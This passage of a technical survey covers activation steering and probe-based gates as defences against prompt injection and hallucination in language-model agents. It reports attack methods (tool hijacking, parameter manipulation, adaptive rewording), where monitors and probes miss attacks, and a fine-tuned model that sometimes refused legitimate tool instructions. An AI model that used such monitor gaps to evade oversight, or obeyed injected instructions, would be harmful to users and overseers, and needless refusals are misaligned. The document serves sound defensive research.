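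On Llama-3.1-8B, the defence reduced attack success only from 37.7% to 30.7%. Russinovich ran no adaptive tests on Gemma-4-31B or GLM-4.5-Air and did not try more than six rounds on any model. This gap is important because attackers with larger budgets have often broken defences that looked strong in shorter tests.

In a harsher test on gpt-oss-20b, the attacker had full access to the model and knew the exact steering vector and dose. It succeeded in 2 of 52 cases. This suggests the defence doesn't rely on secrecy, but the attacker was fairly weak. Against the undefended model, its optimised attacks succeeded in fewer cases (22) than the plain injections it started from (26).

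Russinovich also replayed 2,052 episodes built from attacks that people had written for a public contest, all of which had beaten at least one defence there. None succeeded against CounterSteer. But only 128 worked on undefended gpt-oss-20b, because the contestants had written them for other models, so a fairer count is 128 stopped out of 128.

The defence failed most clearly in a search over different wordings of the same attack on gpt-oss-20b. At least one wording worked in 3 of 18 tool-hijacking cases and in 13 of 18 parameter-manipulation cases. The defence lowered the success rate of each attempt at parameter manipulation from 70.8% to 30.3%, but an attacker who can try 24 wordings needs only one to work.

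### Where the decision to obey is represented

Whether a tool hijack succeeds seems to depend on how the model represents the injected text as it reads it, since editing those representations during prefill stops most of the attacks. Parameter manipulation works differently. On gpt-oss-20b, probes on the injected text barely predicted whether the model would adopt the attacker's value (AUROC 0.527), and probes on the tokens between that text and the reply did no better. Probes on the tokens where the model was writing the value predicted this with an AUROC of 0.824 to 0.903.

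In between, the model typically quoted the injected sentence in its reasoning and then followed it, writing the attacker's value about 1,300 characters into its output. By then the instruction also appeared in the model's own text, which CounterSteer doesn't edit.

Russinovich next steered at the point where the decision becomes readable, editing every decoding step along the direction found there. Attacks succeeded in 4 of 65 cases, compared with 5 of 65 without this extra edit, and the search over wordings still succeeded in 11 of 18. The probe at that point may have detected a decision that the model had already made. The earlier probes didn't find one, but they were linear and looked at only some positions, so they could have missed it.

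The edit's effect also depended on the attack's wording. It reduced the success of parameter attacks that claimed authority by 65–79%, but reduced the success of plain requests by only 34%. The fitting examples varied in how much authority an instruction claimed, so the vector may partly represent a text's authority and miss requests that claim none.

Two other directions show again that a good detector can be useless for steering. One clearly separated new attacks from clean cases, but steering along it left attack success at 29.9%, compared with 30.3% without steering. The other came from role probes like those of Ye and colleagues, who had linked successful attacks to text that resembles a trusted role. In gpt-oss-20b, steering along the role direction alone changed attack success, and the deployed vector includes a small amount of that direction. In Qwen3-30B, the same kind of edit at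 a matched dose had no effect, although the vector fitted to obedience worked. Role confusion may therefore explain obedience better in some models than in others, and a developer can't assume that a direction that steers one model will steer another.

*How Language Models Choose Sides* studied conflicts between system and user instructions and found that Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt in only 10% of them. A linear probe predicted which instruction the model would follow with 97% balanced accuracy, 17 percentage points better than a baseline that used only facts about the prompt. Steering with an average of four probe directions, one for each kind of conflict, raised compliance with the system prompt from 13.2% to 53.0%. Steering worked poorly with directions chosen mainly for how well they separated the outcomes across all the conflicts.

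*Who is In Charge?* reports that a vector meant to make models prioritise system instructions over user instructions instead increased compliance with whichever instruction the model was already more likely to follow. Random vectors also increased compliance. Such a vector could help an attacker whose instruction the model was already likely to follow. This is a good reason to test vectors directly on attacks, as CounterSteer's fourth step does, instead of relying on an improvement in general instruction-following.

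### Instructions the user has authorised

The signal that CounterSteer suppresses is weak or missing when a user tells an assistant to follow the instructions in a file and an attacker has written some of them. In such cases, the model is carrying out the user's request rather than misidentifying the source of the text. A stronger edit might block the attacker's instructions, but it would also tend to block the ones the user wanted followed.

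Russinovich therefore places these cases outside the method's scope. They make up 36 of the 180 AgentDojo cases and account for all 14 attacks that succeeded against the defended gpt-oss-20b in the main run. In the other cases, the defence reduced successful attacks from 55 of 141 to zero. The division is slightly suspect because Russinovich made it after looking at the failures, but it depends only on the wording of the user's request and applies equally to the undefended model. It also doesn't explain every failure on Qwen3-30B, where 5 of the 13 successful attacks had no such authorisation.

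A related problem arises when an attacker adds a false item to a bill that the user has asked the assistant to pay. The false item is data, so the edit has no instruction to suppress. On gpt-oss-20b, AutoDojo succeeded 45.8% of the time in the banking tasks despite the edit, its highest rate in the three settings tested.

For these attacks, Russinovich recommends controls on where each argument came from, much as Mickens does. ROPE, for example, allows a value in a protected argument only if it traces back to the user or to a source the user named. The study didn't combine steering with these controls, so its experiments don't show how well the two would work together.

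### Pruning, scaling and rotating

CachePrune also intervenes on retrieved text during prefill, but it edits the cached keys and values. It estimates which numbers in the cache lead the model to treat the text as an instruction and removes them. No public version existed, so Russinovich wrote one and first checked that it worked on the kind of model and task in the original paper. On gpt-oss-20b, this version reduced AgentDojo attack success from 48.3% to 21.6%, while CounterSteer reduced it to 9.1% in the same comparison.

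That comparison may be unfair to CachePrune. The original method takes its signal from the first token of the reply, but gpt-oss-20b reasons before it answers. In the examples used for fitting, replies that followed the injected instruction and replies that resisted it were identical for the first 4 to 36 tokens. On Llama-3.1-8B, which has no separate reasoning stage, CachePrune did about as well as CounterSteer on AgentDojo (4.5% against 5.0%) and better against AutoDojo (25.2% against 30.7%), though its benign utility was only 80%. CounterSteer's advantage may therefore depend on the kind of model.

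V-Steer, from Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, changes only the cached values. It multiplies each value $v_t$ by a factor $m_t$, so an attention head with weights $a_t$ now outputs

$$o = \sum_t a_t\, m_t\, v_t$$

By default, $m_t$ is 3.5 for the system's instruction, 0.25 for the conflicting one and 1 for everything else. If a head gives the system's instruction a weight of 0.2 and the user's conflicting instruction a weight of 0.6, their effective weights become 0.7 and 0.15. The method edits only the heads in which the lower-priority text contributes more than the system's instruction to the first token of the model's output. Editing every head worked slightly better but made the output collapse into repetition 14 times as often, though still in only 0.29% of cases.

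Zeng and colleagues tested pairs of incompatible demands, such as a system prompt asking for English and a user asking for French. Models followed the system prompt less than 18% of the time without V-Steer and 70–92% of the time with it. On a broader benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B with V-Steer followed rules better than fine-tuned versions of the model, but it scored only 39.1 on the safety tasks, while the best fine-tuned version scored 85.5.

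V-Steer is hard to use against injection because, by default, someone has to locate the conflicting instruction first, usually a stretch of 5 to 20 tokens. In a retrieved email, that means detecting the injection. A simpler variant needs no search because it turns down the entire lower-priority message, but it also turns down the information in that message. On Llama-3.1-8B, this lowered the MMLU score from 66.1% to 57.6%. With milder suppression, the score was 64.2% and the model followed the system message in 60.6% of conflicts, up from 6.8% without any edit. CounterSteer subtracts one direction instead, which is better suited to an email that the assistant still has to summarise.

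*ASIDE* (2025) builds the distinction between instructions and data into the model. Before the first layer, it rotates the vector for every data token by 90 degrees and leaves instruction tokens unchanged. In two dimensions, if the word "send" is $(3, 1)$ in an instruction, it becomes $(-1, 3)$ in data. The two vectors have the same length but are perpendicular, so every layer can distinguish data from instructions. Unlike role tags, which mark only the edges of a passage, the rotation marks every data token, and an attacker can't undo it by writing in a different style.

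The model has to learn during training to ignore commands in data, because the rotation alone doesn't make it do so. Developers therefore can't simply add the rotation to a finished model, as they can a steering vector. *ASIDE* reports that models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families separated instructions from data much better and resisted more direct and indirect injections, without safety training or loss of usefulness. But the work covers only single-turn tasks, in which it is clear what counts as data. An assistant that has to follow some of the instructions in a file would still need a way to identify which ones its user had authorised.

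### Fine-tuning on the same tests

SecAlign fine-tunes a model on pairs of replies so that it prefers the one that ignores an injection over the one that obeys it. Russinovich trained gpt-oss-20b this way on 8,640 pairs and compared the result with the defences that leave the weights unchanged. The table also includes spotlighting, which marks retrieved text and tells the model not to follow instructions in it, and PIGuard, a separate classifier that deletes suspicious tool results.

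| Defence on gpt-oss-20b | AgentDojo attack success | AutoDojo success after six rounds | Parameter manipulation, cases broken by the wording search | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3% | 67.3% | 18 of 18 | 100% |
| CounterSteer | 9.1% | 17.5% | 13 of 18 | 90.6% |
| CachePrune | 21.6% | 30.5% | 17 of 18 | 88.7% |
| Spotlighting | 42.0% | 58.5% | 18 of 18 | 92.5% |
| PIGuard | 1.1% | 16.6% | not tested | 58.2% |
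| SecAlign | separate run | 16.0% | 1 of 18 | 90.4% |

CounterSteer's figures differ slightly from those in the earlier table because they come from another run. PIGuard stops more AgentDojo attacks, but it deletes 56% of harmless tool results.

SecAlign and CounterSteer perform similarly on most measures. In a separate AgentDojo run with shorter replies, attacks succeeded in 9 of 180 cases with SecAlign and 12 of 180 with CounterSteer, a difference too small to show that either is better. All the successful attacks involved instructions the user had authorised, so SecAlign's fine-tuning didn't solve that problem either.

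Fine-tuning has a large advantage against parameter manipulation. SecAlign failed in only 1 of 18 cases in the wording search, and in the single-turn test of this attack it let through none of 70, compared with 3 of 66 for CounterSteer. Training can change how the model behaves at every stage, including when it quotes an injection in its own reasoning, while CounterSteer changes only how the model reads the tool result. But the wordings in the search came from the same families as SecAlign's training examples, so SecAlign might do worse on unfamiliar ones.

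The choice also depends on what a developer can change. SecAlign alters the model for every request, including those that use no tools, and in this test the SecAlign model sometimes refused legitimate instructions in tool results. CounterSteer doesn't change how the model handles requests without tool results, and a developer can adjust the steering strength without retraining. Both methods need access to the model's weights, so a company that only rents access to a closed model can't add either one.

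Russinovich ran every defence in this comparison, including new versions of CachePrune and SecAlign. The developers of the rival defences might have tuned them better. The vectors, test data and individual outputs are public, so other researchers can check the scoring and try stronger attacks against the same vectors.

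## Gates: acting on an internal warning, in trials and in deployed systems

CounterSteer edits every tool result, whether or not it contains an attack. A gate acts only when a score warns of a problem, so the score must be available before the harm and accurate enough to act on.

### Score, threshold and action

A probe turns an activation $h$ into a score $s(h)$, the developer picks a threshold $\tau$, and the software acts whenever $s(h) > \tau$. The action determines how late the score can arrive and how much harm a false alarm does.

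| Action | When the score must arrive | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Decline to answer | Before the user sees the answer | A correct answer lost |
| Search for evidence | Before or during writing | Delay and the price of a search |
| Quarantine a tool result | Before the model acts on it | Information the user wanted |
| Block a tool call | Before the call runs | An unfinished task |
| Ask the user | Before the call or the answer | An interruption |
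| Switch on a steering edit | While the model reads or writes | Some accuracy on harmless text |

To quarantine a tool result, the software has to remove its keys and values from the cache, because they are already there when the probe produces its score. If the software checks the score as soon as the model has read the tool result, it can delete those entries and continue, since no earlier token attended to them. If the model has already written a few hundred tokens of reasoning, the software has to discard those too, because they may also carry the injected instruction.

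A probe that reads the last token of the prompt produces a score before the model writes anything, so the software can still choose between answering, searching and declining. Other probes need part of the response. A probe for invented names, for example, cannot produce a score until the model writes a name, so the software must either hold the text back or withdraw words the user has already seen.

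Checking a model's activations after it has answered can reveal attacks that are not apparent from the answer itself. Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026), in *What the model knows but does not say*, planted instructions in hospital discharge letters that made Gemma 3 27B leave the patient's disease out of its summary. A natural language autoencoder then described the activations of the answer's tokens in words. A language model that never saw the letter flagged one version of the attack in 49 of 50 cases from these descriptions, but in only 2 of 50 from the answers. It wrongly flagged one of 50 clean cases. A covert instruction to recommend a particular drug changed all 50 answers, but the descriptions exposed it in only 7. These results are detection rates and don't show how well a working gate would perform.

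### False alarms when attacks are rare

Suppose one in 1,000 tool results contains an injection, and a detector catches 90% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of clean results. Out of 100,000 tool results, 100 contain injections and the detector catches 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 clean ones, or about 11 false alarms for every attack caught. If $\pi$ is the share of tool results with an injection, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, then

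$$\text{false alarms per attack caught} = \frac{f(1-\pi)}{d\,\pi}$$

Catching every attack would lower this figure only from 11 to 10, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would lower it to about 1. When attacks are this rare, developers gain much more from reducing false alarms than from catching the last few attacks.

False alarms also add up over long tasks. If an assistant reads 20 clean tool results per task and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the gate will interrupt about 18% of such tasks. When Alfano, Stein and colleagues built a probe at the company Reflection AI, they therefore chose its threshold by the share of whole harmless sessions it flagged (*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, 2026).

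A cascade can remove many false alarms by sending suspicious cases to a slower, more accurate check. In the example above, the detector flags 1,089 tool results. If a second model confirms 95% of the real attacks and clears 95% of the false alarms, about 86 attacks and 50 false alarms remain flagged. The second model reads only about 1% of all tool results. But because it also reads the injected text, the attacker may be able to mislead it.

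### What a hallucination gate gives up

Hallucinations are much more common than attacks, so low base rates are less of an obstacle. The main drawback is that the gate also withholds correct answers.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 30 wrong. A gate withholds 20 wrong answers and 10 right ones, which leaves 60 right and 10 wrong. Coverage falls from 100% to 70%. Error among the answers given falls from 30% to about 14% (10 of 70), and error per question asked falls from 30% to 10%.

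Whether the gate is worthwhile depends on how bad a wrong answer is. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses $c$ points, the gate changes the total from $70 - 30c$ to $60 - 10c$, which is an improvement if $c$ is above 0.5. Someone collecting ideas for a story might set $c$ below 0.5, while a lawyer citing cases would set it far higher.

The same reasoning gives a threshold. If $p$ is the probability that an answer is wrong, the system should withhold the answer when

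$$p > \frac{1}{1+c}$$

With $c = 3$, the threshold is 25%. This threshold works only if the probe is calibrated, meaning that about a quarter of the answers it scores at 25% are wrong. A probe calibrated on trivia may not stay calibrated on medical questions.

Searching instead of declining can keep coverage at 100%. If searching yields correct answers to 80% of the 30 withheld questions, the system answers 84 of the 100 questions correctly. Searching for all 100 with the same success rate would give only 80 correct answers and use more than three times as many searches.

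Existing systems often use token probabilities to decide when to search. Huang describes one approach that drafts the next sentence, searches if the draft contains low-confidence words, and then rewrites it. Another waits for a complete draft, which provides more text to search with but also contains more unsupported assumptions. If the draft names the wrong person, further searches may return evidence about that person. A probe-triggered search would need to beat these methods when using the same documents and a similar number of searches.

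Only 3 of the 116 works in Huang's review present methods that mainly control whether a model answers. One method samples several responses and declines to answer when they differ too much, with a threshold set to limit the error rate. That limit may not hold for questions unlike those used for calibration.

Detection results give a rough idea of what a gate on activations might achieve. In an answer with 40 supported entities and 10 invented ones, deleting everything that Obeso and colleagues' better probe flagged would cut the invented share from 20% to about 7%, but would also remove four supported entities. This assumes the answer still makes sense after the deletions, which a real trial would have to check.

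Goodfire's 58% reduction in hallucination is closer to an end-to-end result, but it includes the effect of training, so it doesn't show what a gate would achieve by itself.

### Stopping a hijacked agent

In *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think*, Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose a "circuit breaker" that stops an agent when its activations indicate a hijack. They tested nine open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Each model faced 576 cases, one for each combination of 16 user tasks, nine attacker goals and four types of attack. Without a defence, attacks hijacked 82–100% of runs.

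Zhu and colleagues tested six simple text-based defences on Qwen3-14B, including spotlighting and a language model that judged the text. None lowered the hijack rate, which was 81.9% without any defence and between 83.0% and 88.7% with these defences.

A gate also has little time to act. Depending on the model, 89–100% of the hijacked agents made the attacker's tool call in their first action after reading the injection.

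Zhu and colleagues trained logistic regression probes to separate hijacked runs from normal ones at two positions, where the tool result enters the model and where the model commits to a tool call. When set to flag 5% of normal runs, the probe at the tool result caught 86–100% of hijacked runs across the nine models. In Qwen3-14B, it caught 97.1%, while the probe at the tool call caught only 53.0%. A simpler score, based on how closely the activation aligned with the direction from normal runs to hijacked ones, usually did worse, and caught only 26% of hijacked runs in GLM-4-9B.

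The probe may have detected the injection rather than the hijack. In three of the models, every attack succeeded, so the normal runs can't have included failed attacks, and a probe could do well just by detecting an injection. In Mistral 7B, the probe performed best at layer 2, where it made no mistakes. A perfect score so early in the network could easily come from a surface feature of the text.

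The experiment also measured detection on stored runs. It gives no hijack rate with the circuit breaker on and no count of the ordinary tasks the breaker would interrupt, so it isn't an end-to-end trial. If the 5% false-alarm rate applied to each tool result and one result in 1,000 contained an injection, even a detector that caught every attack would raise about 50 false alarms for each one.

### Edits that wait for a probe

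A gate can also switch on a steering edit:

$$h' = h + g(h)\,\alpha v$$

Here $g(h)$ is 1 when the score passes the threshold and 0 otherwise. In a graded version, $g$ rises with the score, so the edit gets stronger as the risk increases.

A gate leaves most harmless text unedited. Suppose an edit lowers accuracy on questions about a tool result by 10 percentage points. If the edit runs on every tool result, accuracy on harmless ones drops by the full 10 points. If it runs only when a gate flags a result, and the gate has a 1% false-alarm rate, the average drop on harmless tool results is 0.1 points.

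But a gate reduces the edit's protection when it misses attacks. Suppose 48 of 100 attacks succeed against an undefended model, and an always-on edit stops five-sixths of those, leaving 8. If a gate catches 90 attacks at random, about 7 of the caught attacks and 5 of the missed ones will succeed, 12 in total. If all ten missed attacks would have worked, the total rises to about 16. The second case is a concern because Gupta and Tembey found that PIShield and the Jacobian lens caught failed attacks more often than successful ones.

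The gate and the edit can also interfere with each other. If the edit pushes the score below the threshold, a gate that checks every token may switch the edit off, then switch it back on when the score rises again. Keeping the edit on for the rest of the reply avoids this, but a false alarm then does more harm because the edit affects every later token.

### Probes that developers use

Google DeepMind has put activation probes into user-facing versions of Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them, which used probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates, in which false alarms on ordinary requests counted ten times as much as missed attacks.

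Long inputs caused the most trouble. A linear probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 99% of attacks in long inputs. Averaging can hide a short attack. If the attack's ten tokens score 5 each and the other 990 tokens score 0, the average is only 0.05. Using the highest single-token score would catch this attack, but one stray token could then cause a false alarm. One probe that used the highest score flagged 44% of harmless long inputs.

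Kramár and colleagues instead computed a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and took the highest average. In the example, the window that contains the request still scores 5, while a window with one stray token scores only 0.5 if the weights are equal. Their chosen probe missed 3% of attacks in long inputs and flagged 1.2% of harmless ones. This design may also help detect an injected sentence in a long web page, which is much the same problem.

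The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model classifier. Kramár and colleagues also built a cascade that accepts inputs the probe scores below a lower threshold, flags those above a higher one, and sends the rest to a language model. Sending 8% of inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than either the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars were wide. The chosen probe still missed 42% of attacks rewritten to look innocent, and Flash missed 21%.

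Anthropic's published work on probes concerns jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes added almost no computation and did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the model's size. The probes also worked well as the first stage of a cascade. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind now use cascades that start with a probe.

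OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a similar system for catching unauthorised behaviour by OpenAI's own agents. Activation probes form the first layer, followed by a reviewer model, further automated investigation and a human response.

Anthropic's interpretability team is also moving towards monitoring. One of its current aims is to detect misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations.

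All these probes target misuse or misalignment, so their error rates can't be applied to hallucination or injection. A probe for cyberattack requests wouldn't be expected to detect an invented birthday or an injected instruction to forward an email. The results for Gemini show that a large service can run probes, but they don't include field measurements of either failure. Such measurements would require people to check a sample of real cases, including some that the probe didn't flag, to estimate how many failures it missed.

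### What happens to a threshold in use

Alfano and colleagues measured how often a probe raises false alarms outside the data used to set its threshold. Their probe uses activations from Beam, Reflection AI's model, to detect harmful cyber requests and harmful help. They set the threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set. At that threshold, the probe flagged 0.56% of harmless sessions in a separate collection of coding work, 6.9% in recorded deployment data and about 19% in data from the security company Gray Swan. The last figure is imprecise, but the results show that a developer can't assume a false-alarm rate set on one dataset will hold on others.

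The probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while Kimi K3, a language model that read the text, caught 72.7%. For whole sessions, the two were nearly equal, with the probe at 94.1% and Kimi K3 at 92.6%. The probe's main advantage was therefore in locating the harm within a session, which matters for a gate that has to block one tool call and let the next one through.

In 795 of the 2,828 harmful sessions (28%), the first alarm came after the first harmful passage. A gate would have let that passage through, though it might have stopped later ones. If a hijacked agent obeys an injected instruction in its next action, a gate with this kind of delay would often be too late to stop it.

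Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that an automated attacker had used successfully against Beam. If every attack the probe flagged by the end of the response counts as blocked, the success rate falls from 8.27% to 0.56%. But the attacker had received no feedback from the probe, so an adaptive attacker might do better. At least one successful attack also went unflagged for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours tested.

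### What it costs to check every token

In the Beam tests, the software released each token only after the probe had scored it. With 64 users at once and the probe sharing one of the model's four graphics processors, total output fell by 4.8% and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe a fifth processor reduced the loss in output to 0.6%, but this meant using 25% more processors, so output per processor fell by about 20%.

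The Jacobian lens can cost much more, because a full readout scores every word in the vocabulary. For a model with $L$ layers, activations of length $d$ and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, reading $K$ layers adds roughly this fraction of the model's own computation per token:

$$\frac{K(d+V)}{12Ld}$$

GPT-2-medium, a small model from 2019, has 24 layers, activations of length 1,024 and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Reading one layer adds about 17% to the computation needed to run the model, and reading all 24 takes about four times as much computation as running the model. The proportion is lower in large models, where the vocabulary is smaller relative to the rest of the network.

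A gate can watch a fixed list of words instead of the whole vocabulary. The software can compute the words' directions in advance and then take one dot product per word. Watching 1,000 words at five layers of GPT-2-medium adds less than 2% to the computation. In timing tests, the slowdown never fell below about 1.2%, because starting even a tiny calculation on a graphics processor takes time.

A softmax over a short word list makes the probabilities of the listed words add up to one. If the list contains only "injection", "fake" and "fraud", at least one of them will get a probability of a third or more, even when the text is a weather report. A gate should therefore compare each word's raw score with a threshold.

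With a short list of words, the main obstacle to a gate based on the lens is accuracy rather than computation. In Gupta and Tembey's tests on Gemma, a detector built from such words did no better than chance on the attacks that worked.

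## What an experiment must show

Steering studies often report a gain on one kind of test. These gains can shrink or even reverse when researchers add controls, ask for free-text answers or use new data. It makes sense to start with the tests that take the least effort, because a method that fails them doesn't need the others. A gate doesn't need to pass the causal check, but it must pass the other tests.

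### Pushing both ways, against random directions

The first test is a causal check like CounterSteer's, with steering both ways along the vector and a comparison against random vectors of equal size. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) show why the random vectors are needed. They steered Qwen3-14B away from sycophancy (agreeing with users whatever the facts) and measured how strongly it preferred the non-sycophantic of two answers. The fitted vector raised this score by 4.23, but 320 random vectors raised it by 1.12 on average, about a quarter as much. Reversing the fitted vector lowered the score by 3.90, which general disturbance to the model can't explain.

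"Equal size" needs some care, because two vectors of the same length can disturb a model by very different amounts. Luo and colleagues instead adjusted the dose $c$ of each vector $v$ until it had the same effect on unrelated prompts $x$:

$$\kappa = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_{cv}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

Here $p$ is the model's normal distribution over next tokens, $p_{cv}$ is the distribution with the edit, and KL divergence measures how much the two differ.

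A fitted vector can outperform random directions fairly easily, since nearly all of them are almost perpendicular to it. Directions only loosely aligned with the fitted vector (a cosine of about 0.3) had 73% of its effect. Outperforming random directions therefore shows that direction matters, but not that the fitted vector is the only one that works.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) ran similar controls on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and seven behaviours, including hallucination. Over 109 steering settings, the fitted vectors moved the probability of the targeted answer by 12.4 percentage points on average, while random directions barely moved it. These averages pool edits meant to raise a behaviour with edits meant to lower it, so a disturbance that always pushes the same way would mostly cancel out. The result may therefore not be cleaner than the one for Qwen3-14B,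 although it looks that way.

A vector can also pass these controls and still change the wrong property. Luo and colleagues wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one where the user gets the fact wrong and one where the user gets it right. They tested two models and scored each in two ways. In all four tests, steering made the model favour the correct fact more when the user was wrong, so a study that included only mistaken users would have reported four successes. But in three of the tests, steering also made the model favour the correct fact less when the user was right, so the vector had probably made the model more likely to contradict the user.

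### Free text instead of multiple choice

Many steering studies measure which of two prewritten answers the model prefers. On two-option questions from TruthfulQA, Raj's hallucination vectors shifted the models' preferences in the intended direction in seven of eight cases.

Raj then gave each model 24 open prompts per behaviour and had another language model score the replies from 0 to 4. The average hallucination score was 1.86 without steering and about 2.08 with steering in either direction, so steering meant to reduce hallucination seems to have increased it. This is probably because the model has to recall facts that a multiple-choice question would supply, and any disturbance can make recall worse. The increase is small, though, and Raj didn't check the scores against human ratings.

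Free text also revealed a failure that multiple choice couldn't have. When Raj steered Llama 3.1 towards hallucination, the model never finished its reply to 5 of the 24 prompts. Raj left these prompts out of both the steered and unsteered scores. That keeps the comparison paired, but a developer would want to count the unfinished replies as failures.

Human ratings matter because automatic judges can be inaccurate. Luo and colleagues had three people rate free-text replies and compared their ratings with an automatic judge's. The judge's F1 score, averaged over the categories, was 0.562, well below the 0.80 they had required in advance. When the user was wrong, steering raised the share of replies with the correct fact, as rated by people, by 17 percentage points in DeepSeek-V2-Lite but by only 1.6 points in Qwen3-14B. With ready-made answers, which are easier to measure, Qwen had passed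 one of its two tests and DeepSeek neither, wrongly suggesting that steering worked better in Qwen.

### Cheaper rivals

Steering needs access to a model's activations, a labelled dataset and a search for the right layer and dose. A developer should want to know whether a paragraph of instructions would do as well. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared the options on 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Each method had to bring the concept into replies to unrelated requests. A language model rated each reply 0, 1 or 2 for the concept ($c$), for following the request ($i$) and for fluency ($f$), and the overall score was

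$$S = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

or zero if any rating was zero. A fluent, relevant reply that only half expresses the concept scores $3/(1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.5$. A reply that repeats "bridge bridge bridge" scores 0.

| Method | Detecting the concept (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, fine-tuning that edits activations | not tested | 0.741 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
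| ReFT-r1, a direction trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting clearly performed best, and its lead was larger on the 9-billion-parameter model. The probe was nearly the best at detection but among the worst at steering.

Later work has narrowed the gap. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, chose sparse-autoencoder features more carefully and got results close to LoRA's but still below prompting's. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods and found that some newer steering methods beat prompting on AxBench's score. But any steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also did more damage, averaged across eleven side effects.

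These results may not carry over directly to hallucination or injection. Developers train chat models to follow requests like "mention the Golden Gate Bridge", so prompting has an advantage in AxBench that it may not have when the request is "don't state anything you don't know". Still, in the original test of Inference-Time Intervention, examples in the prompt also beat steering on TruthfulQA. Prompting is probably a weaker baseline for injection, because the attacker's text competes with the developer's instructions.

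Combining steering with prompting is also worth testing. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) steered the topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability of summaries in 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Steering gave stronger control than prompting in small models and about equal control in large ones. Prompting with moderate steering gave the best balance of control and quality.

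### Side effects

Braun and colleagues also found that strong steering causes hallucination, even when the vector has nothing to do with truth. Above a steering strength of about 2, models began to invent facts that fitted the steered property, such as good news in a summary steered towards positive sentiment. At still higher strengths, they repeated the same words. Steering sentiment caused more invention than steering readability, and the output of larger models deteriorated less. Anyone who steers against prompt injection should therefore check whether the assistant's summaries become less accurate.

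Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, measured such spillover systematically. They applied five steering methods to three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, aiming each time at harmfulness, hallucination or bias, and then tested the model on 17 datasets. Their measure of spillover is

$$E = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d}\left(y'_d - y_d\right)^2}$$

where $y_d$ and $y'_d$ are the scores before and after steering on each of the $n$ datasets the edit wasn't aimed at. Squaring stops gains and losses from cancelling. If one score rises by 10 points and another falls by 10, the average change is zero but $E$ is 10.

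Hallucination was harder to steer than harmfulness. In Gemma-2-2B, four of the five methods made hallucination worse on average. In Llama-3.1-8B, two methods raised accuracy on Wikipedia questions by 50% relative to the baseline, but the same kind of hallucination hardly changed in the other two models.

Interventions that reduced hallucination usually had only small side effects, with some odd exceptions. Steering against answers that contradict a supplied text made Gemma's political answers more left-leaning and Llama's more right-leaning. Even a conditional edit, which is meant to limit side effects, made Llama more willing to answer harmful requests and more openly biased. Researchers testing only summaries would not have looked for these changes.

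One way to limit the damage is to set a budget for it before choosing the dose. Raj picked the dose $\alpha$ with the largest effect on behaviour among those that satisfied

$$\min_k L_k(\alpha) \ge -\varepsilon$$

where $L_k$ is the lower end of the 95% interval for the change in accuracy on benchmark $k$, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest acceptable loss. The three benchmarks covered general knowledge, science questions and common sense. Raj then froze the layer and dose and tested them on fresh questions, so a bad result couldn't lead to another round of tuning.

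| Largest acceptable loss | Settings where some steering was allowed (of 56) | Of these, effective and within budget on fresh questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

The low figure for the one-point budget partly reflects sample size. If an edit corrects 2.5% of the model's answers to 1,500 questions and makes another 2.5% wrong, overall accuracy doesn't change, but the interval still reaches about 1.1 points below zero, so this harmless edit would fail. The effect on behaviour was much more stable, with an average gain of 0.125 on the data used for selection and 0.124 on fresh data.

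The budget also doesn't limit losses on tasks outside its benchmarks. At the three-point setting, accuracy on grade-school mathematics, which wasn't among the three benchmarks, fell by 10.24 points on average. This average comes from only 64 questions per setting, and most of the individual drops were within the margin of error, but it is large enough to take seriously. A developer should choose benchmarks that resemble the product's work.

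### Instructions the assistant should follow

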